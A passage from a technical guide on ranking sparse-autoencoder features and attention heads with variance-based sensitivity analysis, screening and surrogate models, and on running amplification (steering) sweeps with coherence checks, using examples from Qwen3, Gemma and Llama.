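| Ablating 16,384 features one at a time | 16,385 | 1.6 million | 6 hours |
| Two-matrix, 50 features | 52,000 | 5.2 million | 20 hours |

A sample size of 1,000 is not excessive. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, say that estimating one input's index to within 10% commonly requires up to 10,000 runs, although quasi-random sequences can sometimes reduce this by a factor of ten.

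These figures assume a measure such as a logit difference, which needs one pass through the model. Scoring generated text takes far more compute, because the model generates it one token at a time and a judge model then reads it. If the analyst averages 20 responses of 200 tokens in each state, 52,000 states require about a million responses and 208 million tokens for a single prompt. Replacing a judge's score with a logit difference can therefore save as much compute as a round of screening does.

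The analyst can reduce the computation in two ways without losing information. Removing features at layer 18 of a 28-layer model leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the analyst can store their output once and rerun only the last third or so of the network. With a keep probability of 1/2, reusing the scores of repeated rows lowers the number of rows to score for 50 features from 52,000 to about 27,000.

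A regression on random coalitions takes fewer runs for a short list of features but needs many runs for a long one. With an intercept, a term for each feature and a term for each pair, the regression has 137 coefficients for 16 features, 5,051 for 100 and 500,501 for 1,000. Unless the analyst assumes that most coefficients are zero, she needs at least as many runs as coefficients.

### Dropping inactive features

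The first step in narrowing the list of features takes only one normal run of the model, which shows which features are active on the prompt. The analysis can skip the rest, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. If the SAE activates about 80 features per token, a 20-token prompt can activate at most about 1,600 features, and usually fewer because many recur from token to token.

For removal at a single layer, this step loses no interactions, since the analyst computes all the feature strengths before she removes anything. When the candidates span several layers, it can miss backup features. Removing a feature at layer 10 may activate one at layer 20 that was inactive in the normal run, and a list based on the normal run would not include it. The step also doesn't suit steering or donor replacement, which can introduce features that the prompt did not activate.

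### Testing features in groups

The analyst can next divide the remaining features into groups and compute one index per group. In the safest version, every feature keeps its own random switch, and the analyst redraws all the switches in a group at once. The group's total index then includes every variance term that involves at least one member, so no member can have a higher total index than the group. If the group's index is close to zero, she can discard all its members. With 600 features in 30 groups of 20, computing the group indices takes 32,000 evaluations at $N=1{,}000$, compared with 602,000 for one index per feature.

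Giving the whole group a single switch is simpler but can hide the effects of its members. If one member raises the refusal score and another lowers it by the same amount, switching both leaves the score unchanged. Two features combined by an exclusive-or rule also show no effect, because the output is the same with both on as with both off. Giving a feature one switch for all the tokens where it is active carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

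Sequential bifurcation can use even fewer runs than there are features. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes it as testing inputs in groups, then repeatedly subdividing the groups to isolate the influential inputs. If only one of 1,024 features matters, repeated halving finds it in about 20 runs.

This search can miss redundant features if every test starts from the normal run. In the example $Y=(A\text{ or }B)+0.5\,C$, removing a group that contains both A and B lowers the score by 1. If the analyst then splits A and B into different halves, removing either half has no effect. An effect that disappears after a split is a sign of redundancy, and the analyst should keep that group whole for the main analysis. If A and B start in different groups, she sees no effect from removing either group, so it is worth repeating the search with a different random grouping.

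### Screening by elementary effects

The statistician Max Morris published the most widely used screening method in 1991. The analyst sets all the features to a random state and runs the model. She then changes each feature once, in turn, rerunning the model after each change without undoing the earlier ones. For $d$ features, this takes $d+1$ runs and gives one effect per feature, called an elementary effect. Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation of 4 to 10 repetitions, each from a new random state.

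For each feature, the analyst reports the mean absolute effect $\mu^*$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the effects. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling in the mean. A large $\mu^*$ means that the feature is influential. A large $\sigma$ means that its effect depends on the state, either because it interacts with other features or because the response to it is nonlinear.

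In a test by Iooss and Lemaître on a flood model with eight inputs, five repetitions of Morris screening took 45 runs. Three inputs (the river's length, its width and its upstream level) had no visible influence on either the overflow or the cost of the dyke, so they fixed all three before computing indices that need more runs. Fixing inputs saves more runs when those indices must be more precise. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that a variance-based analysis of 12 inputs needs 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening.

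For on/off features, an elementary effect is, up to sign, the ablation effect $\Delta_i$ measured from a random state. Since the total index ranks features by the average of $\Delta_i^2$, Morris screening with a keep probability of 1/2 estimates that ranking from a small sample, as long as the analyst averages the squares. Averaging absolute values can give a different order. In the three-feature example, A, B and C all have a mean absolute effect $\mu^*$ of 0.5, but the mean squares are 0.5 for A and B and 0.25 for C.

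With so few repetitions, Morris screening can miss effects that appear only in unusual states. A's effect appears only when B is missing, so ten random starts have a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing it. If an effect appears only when four particular features are all missing, ten starts miss it slightly more than half of the time. The method also doesn't show which features interact.

### Gradients at the normal run

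Screening 600 features with ten repetitions takes 6,010 runs per prompt. Gradients can score all of them in the time of a few runs. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each number in an activation, and one backward pass through the network computes all these slopes together. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $f_i\,d_i$ from the activation $h$, so the estimated ablation effect is

$$\hat\Delta_i=f_i\,d_i\cdot\nabla_h Y$$

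summed over the tokens where the feature is active. Researchers call this kind of estimate attribution patching when the replacement comes from another prompt. It then takes two forward passes and one backward pass for every component, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token, far too many to test separately.

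Kramár and colleagues used the estimates to decide the order in which to test components directly. False positives do little harm in this scheme, because the direct test exposes them, but a component with a wrongly low estimate may never get a test. They found two common causes of such misses:

- **Saturation.** If an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, its slope is almost zero even though a large change would move it. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, corrects this for less than the cost of two forward passes.
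- **Cancellation.** A component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so that a small error in either makes the total look negligible. Repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked each time reveals many of these cases.

In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important neurons and attention components with less computation than the alternatives, which included random subsets and hierarchical grouping. The tests did not cover SAE features.

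Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the remaining error to nonlinearity in the later layers. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They propose a reliability score,

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A score well below 1 means that the estimate is probably accurate, while a score near 1 means that curvature could change its size or even its sign. Adding $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate corrects much of the error. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

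None of these corrections helps with redundancy, because they all bring the estimate closer to the effect of removing one component from the normal run. For A in the example, that effect is zero. If the "A or B" part is $\min(1,A+B)$ and both strengths are 1, the sum is well past the point where the output levels off, so the slope and curvature are zero too. A gradient taken at the normal run therefore misses a backup just as ablation does, and using it to shorten the list can remove features that a variance-based analysis is supposed to find.

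Second derivatives can in principle estimate interactions between pairs. Zhang and Wang leave these estimates out because they would require on the order of $n^2$ extra products. For SAE features at one layer, $n$ products are enough, since the analyst can multiply $H$ by one feature's contribution and compare the result with every other feature's contribution. But these estimates also describe only behaviour near the normal run, and for A and B they would be zero.

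### Gradients at random states

Taking the gradients at random states instead brings redundant features back into view. The analyst multiplies each feature's strength by a random factor $x_i$ between 0 and 1, runs the model forward and backward, and repeats this for many draws. The mean squared slope then limits the total index from above. For independent, uniformly distributed factors, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, give the bound

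$$T_i\le\frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \nu_i=E\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The table applies it to $Y=\min(1,A+B)+0.5\,C$.

| Feature | Slope at the normal run | Mean squared slope | Upper bound | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same for B) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The slope at the normal run puts C first, whereas the bound gives the same order as the total index.

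Calculating all the slopes in one state takes at most four to six times as much compute as an ordinary evaluation, whether the list has 50 features or 16,384. Doing this for a thousand random states therefore takes about as much compute as 5,000 evaluations.

The bounds are better for discarding features than for ranking the important ones. In a standard test function with eight inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss report a bound of 3.83 for an input whose total index is 0.79. That bound is no help because an index cannot exceed 1. The four weakest inputs have bounds of about 0.0005, so an analyst could safely drop them. For highly nonlinear functions, ranking by mean squared slope can give a very different order from ranking by total index. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) uses weighted slopes because the ordinary bounds can be too large.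 *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) fits an approximation to the slopes that gives both lower and upper bounds.

This kind of screening can miss interactions that involve a sharp threshold, because the slope is large only in a narrow band of states that a modest sample may miss entirely. It also needs a behaviour measure with a slope, which rules out yes/no flags and judges' grades. The factors must also vary over a wide range, because over a narrow one neither the slopes nor the total index reveals redundancy.

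### Surrogate models and sparse interactions

A surrogate model is an approximation that takes little compute to run. The analyst fits it to a limited number of real evaluations and then analyses it in place of the original. The pairwise regression is one example, but it omits every interaction among three or more features. Two related methods can keep these interactions by assuming that only a few interactions have large effects, however many features each one involves.

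Both methods write the output as a sum with one coefficient for every possible group of features. With a keep probability of 1/2, these coefficients are the same, up to sign, as those in the regression on the $\varphi$ variables when that regression includes groups of all sizes. They also give the total indices in the same way. Butler and colleagues list each feature's sum of squared coefficients under the name "influence" but do not use it to report Sobol' indices.

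Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, find the large coefficients with a technique borrowed from communications engineering:

1. Choose the coalitions in structured families instead of at random. Each family reveals 256 sums, and every coefficient falls into one of them.
2. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. Repeat each family with shifted coalitions. A shift changes a coefficient's sign depending on which features are in its group, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. An error-correcting code determines the shifts, which lets the method tolerate some noise.
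4. Subtract each identified coefficient from the other sums that contain it, and look again for sums with one large coefficient.

With their settings, the method needs about $3\times 256\times 5\times\log_2 n$ evaluations per prompt, or about 38,000 for 1,000 features. That is far fewer than the 500,501 coefficients of a full pairwise model, but still a lot. The experiments varied words and sentences in a prompt, not features inside the network. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the interactions are not sparse, for example when the variance is spread across thousands of small ones.

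ProxySPEX reduces the number of evaluations about tenfold. It evaluates ordinary random coalitions and fits the results with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. It then calculates the coefficients exactly from the trees and keeps the largest. In two of the tests, about 200 coefficients were enough.

The trees work well because large interactions usually come with large effects from smaller groups of the same features. Butler and colleagues listed the largest coefficients in two tasks, each belonging to a group of features. When they removed one feature from a group, the smaller group was also on the list more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX's trees do poorly where this pattern fails, as they did in a simulation with five-way interactions and no lower-order effects. The simplest example is exclusive-or, where neither feature has an effect of its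 own to guide a tree's first split.

#### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads inside Llama-3.1-8B. They took three groups of three layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), with 96 heads in each group. For each group they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads, set the output of the other heads to zero, and measured accuracy on 120 history questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each group took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

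They then used the fitted surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than the Lasso (a first-order regression that sets weak coefficients to zero) and the best of 5,000 random subsets in all three groups of layers and at all three pruning levels. This is the most direct evidence so far that modelling interactions can improve the choice of components inside a language model.

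Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, mainly because of interactions within a layer. Ma, Mei and Sala found the opposite trend when they removed SAE features. The setup may explain part of the difference, because accuracy tends to show more interaction than logits do. Butler and colleagues also scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate for the missing ones. Each head's contribution then depends on how many others are present, which creates within-layer interactions even in a linear network.

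#### Ignoring interactions altogether

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and treat all interactions as noise. They remove random sets of heads, each usually 1% to 5% of the total, chosen so that every head is removed about equally often. A Lasso regression then estimates each head's separate effect. If only $k$ of $n$ heads matter and their effects roughly add up, compressed sensing theory suggests that on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ runs are enough.

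The method was compared with ablation on the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how far accuracy fell when each method's five highest-ranked heads were removed.

| Method | Evaluations | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order regression | 100 | 48.4 |
| Ablating each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Ablating every head again after each removal | 5,120 | 55.4 |

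An evaluation here means running the model on 100 problems. Tuning requires additional evaluations. Bair and colleagues recommend trying three numbers of runs and three removal rates, which takes 1,800 evaluations if every combination uses new sets. This is more than ablating each head once would take. Repeated ablation did the most damage, as one would expect if some heads compensate for others.

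The first-order method and ProxySPEX had similar results in a separate comparison on the same model. Removing the five heads that ProxySPEX found with 500 evaluations lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 41.9 points. Removing the five that the first-order method found with 300 evaluations lowered it by 41.1 points. On a second arithmetic test, removing either set lowered accuracy by 61.2 points. The first-order method searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16.

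This comparison is good evidence that a first-order method can find a few dominant heads with little computation, but weak evidence about whether interactions matter, for three reasons. Bair and colleagues ran ProxySPEX with only 500 evaluations because they lacked the resources for more, whereas its developers used 5,000 for the same number of heads. Two heads alone, both in the layers that ProxySPEX searched, account for a fall of about 35 points, so any method that found those two would score well. The comparison also reports only one result per method, although the first-order method's results varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 4 to 10 points.

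The lower part of the first-order ranking is much less reliable. With 300 evaluations, its top five heads included only 53% of the top five heads from ordinary ablation, on average.

The removal rate also explains why the Lasso did well here but worse than ProxySPEX in the pruning experiment. Random subsets in that experiment left out about half of the heads, so combinations of missing heads were common. If each run removes 2% of the heads, two particular heads are missing together in about one run in 2,500, so a set of 100 runs will rarely include that combination. The first-order method therefore detects much the same effects as ordinary ablation, and it would usually miss two heads that can each compensate for the other's removal.

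### A worked budget

Suppose an analyst wants to rank features by their influence on refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. She has 100 harmful requests and a dictionary of 16,384 features at one layer, and she measures refusal as a logit difference. About 600 features are active on each request.

| Step | Evaluations per prompt | Prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the model normally and list the active features | 1 | 100 | 100 |
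| 2. Remove each active feature alone | 600 | 100 | 60,000 |
| 3. Compute slopes at 100 random states | 500 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 4. Morris screening of 150 features, ten repetitions | 1,510 | 100 | 151,000 |
| 5. Random coalitions of 50 features | 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |
| 6. Random removal of discarded features | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 7. Two-matrix design for 50 features | 52,000 | 10 | 520,000 |
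| Total | | | 1.1 million |

The total is about 1,500 times smaller than the 1.6 billion evaluations needed for the whole dictionary. At the speed measured for Llama-3.1-8B, it would take a little over four hours on one GPU, and probably less for Qwen3-1.7B, which is a smaller model.

The ablation ranking from step 2 is the baseline that the final ranking has to beat. To choose the 150 features for step 4, the analyst should combine those with the largest ablation effects and those with the largest mean squared slopes, then add the strongest feature on each prompt so that averaging doesn't hide rare features. If the model becomes incoherent when she scales 600 features at once, she can skip step 3 and apply Morris screening to all 600, with fewer features missing at a time. Steps 3 and 4 would then take 601,000 evaluations together instead of 201,000.

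In step 5, the 50 features have 1,275 single and pair terms. The analyst can fit the pairwise regression and the boosted trees to 2,500 of the coalitions and test both on the other 500. For comparison, the largest budget in ProxySPEX's main tests, $8n\log_2 n$, is about 2,260 for 50 features.

Step 6 checks the screening with a diagnostic from Kramár and colleagues, who remove random subsets of the components that the screening left out and compare the results with and without each component. This gives an upper limit on the largest effect the screening could have missed. The analyst should do this 100 times from the normal run and 100 times with the ten highest-ranked features removed, because only the second set can reveal a backup that takes over when those ten are missing.

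Step 7 uses almost half of the budget, and she needs it only if the surrogates predict the held-out coalitions poorly. Otherwise, she can compute the total indices from the better surrogate, pool them across prompts in proportion to each prompt's variance, and use the bootstrap to see which ranks are stable. Before relying on the ranking, she should also generate text in about 30 of the feature states. Five responses per prompt in each state would give 15,000 responses, or about 3 million tokens at 200 tokens each. Using generated text throughout step 5, with 20 responses per state, would take 1.2 billion tokens.

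## Running an amplification sweep

A feature that is inactive on every prompt in the sample has a total index of zero under removal, but it may still be able to change the model's behaviour. An amplification sweep tests this by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations at increasing strengths and recording the behaviour at each one.

### How a sweep relates to the indices

Let $\alpha_i$ be the amount of feature $i$'s direction that the analyst adds. A sweep traces the curve

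$$g_i(\alpha)=E\big[Y\mid \alpha_i=\alpha,\ \alpha_j=0\ \text{for all } j\neq i\big]$$

where the average runs over prompts and sampled responses. The first-order index comes from a similar curve that also averages over random strengths of the other features. If the features' effects add up, the two curves have the same shape. If the features interact, the curves can be completely different.

Suppose the behaviour measure is $Y=a(1-2b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features, each between 0 and 1. Raising $a$ to 1 with $b$ at 0 takes the score from 0 to 1, while raising $b$ with $a$ at 0 leaves it at 0. These two sweeps would rank the first feature higher. But when both strengths vary uniformly and independently, the first-order index is 0 for the first feature and 0.75 for the second, because the direction of $a$'s effect depends on $b$. The total indices are 0.25 and 1, so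 the second feature ranks higher on both indices.

A sweep also misses a feature that acts only in combination with another, as in the earlier two-threshold example. But it shows the direction of the effect and the strength at which it begins, which a sensitivity index does not.

### The procedure

1. Choose the features, the layer and the behaviour measure before reading any steered text.
2. Set several strengths on each side of zero, relative to the normal size of the activations, and include zero itself.
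3. Choose prompts on which the behaviour could appear, and add unrelated tasks such as recipes.
4. Generate several responses to each prompt at each strength, with the same random seeds throughout.
5. Score every response for behaviour and for coherence, and read a sample at each strength.
6. Repeat the sweep with random directions of the same size.

A sweep of 40 features at eight strengths, with 30 prompts and four responses per prompt, produces 38,400 responses, or about 7.7 million tokens at 200 tokens each. Including 20 random directions increases the total by half. A first pass with two or three strengths greatly reduces the number of responses needed if most features turn out to have no effect.

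Keeping a separate curve for each prompt is useful because the average can be misleading. If the behaviour switches on abruptly, but at a different strength on each prompt, the average curve will rise smoothly and make the effect look gradual. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that some concepts respond in reverse, so opposite effects on different prompts could also cancel in the average.

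### A scale for the strength

The same coefficient can produce a small change relative to the activations in one model and a large change in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports the average length of the steered activations in three small chat models: 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding 10 units along a direction is therefore a change of 0.6% of the average length in Qwen3-1.7B and 29% in Llama-3.1-8B.

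| Unit of strength | What it allows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activation's length | Comparing features, layers and models | Ignores how strong the feature normally gets |
| Multiple of the feature's maximum activation | Seeing how far the sweep leaves the feature's normal range | Depends on the text used to find the maximum |
| Standard deviations of the feature's activation | Testing small, realistic changes | Very small for rare features |
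| Angle through which the activation turns | Comparing different steering methods | Ignores changes in length |

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses the last of these, with angles from 0° to 180°, because it compares methods that rotate the activation with methods that add to it. For ordinary steering, the first and last units are closely related. If the direction is perpendicular to the activation, adding $r$ times the activation's length along it multiplies that length by $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and turns the activation by an angle whose cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$.

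The result of this formula depends on which tokens the average length covers. On Qwen3-1.7B, one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's single-feature changes was 1,000 units, or 63% of the average length of 1,577 over the prompt tokens, including the special tokens that mark the chat format. Over the response tokens, the average was only about 840, which makes the change 119%. The cosine they measured, 0.64, matches the 119% figure. A few tokens with very large activations probably inflated the prompt average, so the median is a safer basis for the scale.

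The strengths should be closer together near zero. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), one steering parameter saturated almost at once and behaved like an on/off switch, so a sweep with wide steps would have missed the whole transition.

### Choosing features worth sweeping

Labels for SAE features usually come from the text that activates them, which may have little to do with the effect of amplifying them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

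For both scores, they apply the model's output weights directly to a feature's direction and take the 20 tokens with the highest logits. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly on a neutral prompt and take the most highly ranked of the 20 tokens. The score is that token's probability, reduced slightly if its rank is low, minus the same quantity without amplification.

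In two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. Amplifying an output feature for hair produced fluent sentences that mentioned hair. Amplifying an input feature that fires on the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school".

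Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 excluded about 60% of the features and clearly improved the average steering result. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original SAE results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The gain over their own unfiltered features was smaller, with the strictest filter raising the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching their activations to the topic tags of forum posts, and found that also using the output score improved results only modestly.

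The output score is less suitable for safety work because twenty tokens can represent a simple concept like hair but not a complex one like deception, and features in the middle layers tend to score low on both measures. An analyst looking for a complex behaviour would do better to screen candidate features with her own behaviour measure at one or two amplification strengths.

A feature that is easy to interpret may still be poor for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering performance. The rank correlation (Kendall's) was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. This compares whole SAEs, so it is only indirect evidence about features within a single SAE. When Wang and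 colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering scores were 52.5% higher than when they selected features by output score, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

Statistical scores can mislead too. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the coefficients used to discover features were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering and had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

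#### Forecasting side effects

Steering one feature usually disturbs others. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict these side effects for 300 features in each of four models. He measured how consistently steering a feature changed the logits across contexts, and how many features at a later layer moved per unit of effect. The predictors, which required no steering, included how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary and which features tend to fire with it.

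These predictors ranked features better than firing frequency did, by 0.19 in rank correlation for Gemma-2-2B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B. On new features and new text, the Llama features predicted to be clean disturbed about 26% fewer later features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy, but the effects of the two groups were equally consistent. In Pythia-70M, only consistency improved. The main tests used one small strength, and in GPT-2 small the reduction in disturbance was smaller when Duan doubled that strength. The predictions may help decide which features to sweep first, but they cannot replace measuring side effects at the strengths used in the sweep.

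In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each feature's threshold, which they defined as the lowest strength on their grid that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to have lower thresholds, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546, but the predictors gave almost no information about the thresholds' actual values. Duan found that such features in GPT-2 small also disturbed more of the later features. If both patterns hold in one model, the features that are easiest to steer are also the least specific.

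At the deepest layer that Khan and colleagues tested in Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold. Such features should be reported as having thresholds above the largest strength tested, not as having no effect.

### Checking coherence

Strong enough steering breaks the text, and broken text can raise or lower a behaviour score by accident. Khan and colleagues excluded responses that were shorter than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or had very low probability under the unsteered model. At one layer this removed about 24% of the results.

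Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that filters of this kind miss a common failure. Their standard detector flagged a response if it had fewer than 20 characters, the same word six times in a row, or 21 identical characters in a row. In one condition it flagged nothing, although lexical diversity (distinct words divided by total words) had fallen to 35% of its level in unsteered responses to the same prompts. The model was repeating whole phrases, so no word appeared enough times in a row to trigger the detector.

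Probability under the unsteered model does not solve this, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In one case, a string of words separated by commas had an average surprise per token only 1.3 times normal. A real change of style is also surprising, so a strict limit would discard the responses the analyst is looking for. The measure does catch nonsense that the repetition rules miss. Diversity can also miss bad output. Under another condition, it was 17% above normal while the standard detector flagged 54.2% of the responses.

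The analyst should record all three measures because each detects failures that another misses. The analyst can also easily record response length, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does in its sweeps.

An amplification sweep should score each response for both behaviour and coherence, because coherence alone is not evidence that a feature works. Anthropic researchers reported a "sweet spot" of strengths at which steering left a model's general abilities intact. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that a feature with little influence on the model would pass the same test.

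### Reading a response curve

The table shows invented data for a sweep of one feature, with 100 responses at each strength. Strength is a fraction of the median activation length. The behaviour measured is agreeing with a user's false statement, and a response counts as intact if it passes all the coherence checks.

| Strength | Agrees | Intact | Agrees and intact | Agrees, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
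| 0 | 4 | 98 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 97 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 96 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 93 | 36 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 84 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 41 | 40 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The clearest evidence is at 0.3, where agreement is far above the random direction's and nearly all the text is intact. Under Khan and colleagues' 10-point rule, the threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The rise at 0.2 is uncertain because the 95% intervals for 4 and 12 out of 100 overlap (about 2% to 10% and 7% to 20%). More responses at 0.2 and 0.25 would resolve the uncertainty.

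The second column falls after its peak at 0.4 because of broken text. Among intact responses, agreement keeps rising, from 60% at 0.4 to 75% at 0.6. However, the 75% is not reliable, because the 40 intact responses may come from prompts on which the model agrees more readily. It is better to report the counts in all the columns than a percentage of the intact responses.

An analyst who picks the strength with the highest score should measure its effect again on other responses, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 20 strengths per feature and therefore used cross-validation, choosing the strength on some responses and scoring it on the rest.

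A curve can also fall without any breakdown. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which steering changes the probability of each token $z$ to

$$p_z(\alpha)\propto p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha m_z}$$

where $m_z$ is how strongly the direction favours that token. The logarithm of $p_z(\alpha)$ then has the slope $m_z-\bar m(\alpha)$, where $\bar m(\alpha)$ is the average of $m$ over the tokens the steered model would produce. This average rises with $\alpha$ because steering makes the favoured tokens more common. A token's probability therefore grows until the average overtakes its own $m_z$, and then shrinks. Only the most favoured tokens keep growing.

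As amplification increases, the probability of a single phrase can peak and then fall, while the total probability of all the words for the target concept rises in an S-shape. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. A sweep that counts only one phrase can therefore miss that the concept is still getting stronger, so the behaviour measure should cover many wordings. The peak also moves from prompt to prompt, which is another reason to keep each prompt's curve separate.

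### A grid of conditions and strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually test a feature's label in only one cell of a larger grid. The grid's columns are intervention strengths, from strong suppression to strong amplification, and its rows are three conditions: one feature alone, several features together, and a random direction.

The small chat models in this study answer open-ended questions about themselves with a narrow, repetitive vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B talks about consciousness and reality, and Gemma-2-2B keeps saying that it is an AI without feelings. The experiments steered features that were more active in such answers than in recipes or car-repair instructions. Everything ran on a laptop, where a sweep of about 600 responses took half an hour.

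The table shows curves for three Qwen features. The first two rows give the share of responses with philosophical vocabulary, and the third gives the share with an AI disclaimer.

| Feature's label | Strong suppression | Moderate suppression | None | Moderate amplification | Strong amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Metaphysical questions | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
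| AI disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The art feature has a steady, mostly coherent effect. The metaphysics feature's effect seems to reverse under strong amplification, but 88.9% of those responses were word loops or nonsense. The disclaimer feature's effect changes in kind under moderate amplification, where the model stopped saying that it had no feelings and began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Someone who tested only suppression would have concluded that the feature's label was right.

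The new voice was usually not fully coherent, with only 12 of the 96 steered responses free of recycled phrases and excessive repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. In Gemma, moderately suppressing the disclaimer feature changed the voice but left lexical diversity at 98% of normal. The disclaimer rate fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of responses in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%.

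It is unclear how common such changes are. An automatic screen of 50 Qwen features, with 12,000 responses, flagged one feature, whose output was broken text. The screen also missed the disclaimer feature because it tested for a drop in a feature's usual vocabulary, and the disclaimer feature's vocabulary became more common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the null result mainly to Qwen, whose text becomes repetitive at about the strength where its style would change.

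#### Three features together

The second condition combined the Qwen features for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, whose directions are nearly perpendicular. Moderately suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. When all three were suppressed at the same strength, the model kept the format of a recipe but filled it with invented codes and product names, and it kept repeating one phrase when explaining a car engine.

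Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the features can substitute for one another but that the model needs at least some of them to produce meaningful content. The experiment does not quite establish this, because it suppresses a feature by subtracting a fixed amount of its direction, even on tokens where the feature is inactive. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 units higher in answers about the model itself than in practical ones, but the sweep subtracted 500. Unless the feature is far stronger on particular tokens, most of that subtraction went beyond removing the feature and pushed the model in the opposite direction. Setting all three features to zero would test whether the model needs them.

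The joint change is also larger than each single-feature change. The sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length is $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73) times as long as each one, and here the factor was 1.91 because the directions overlap slightly. A comparison at equal total size is therefore fairer, and it can change the result a lot. Amplifying the features instead produced philosophical vocabulary in 88.9% of the practical answers under joint steering and in none under single-feature steering at the same coefficient. At equal total size, the figures were 88.9% for joint steering and 55.6% for single-feature steering.

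### Random directions of the same size

The third condition tests whether any change of that size would do the same damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 50 random directions and scaled them to change the length and angle of Qwen's activations about as much as the joint suppression did. They then counted the responses that contained invented codes instead of content.

| Condition | Responses with codes | Rate | 95% interval |
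|---|---|---|---|
| Three features suppressed together | 7 of 72 | 9.7% | 4.8% to 18.7% |
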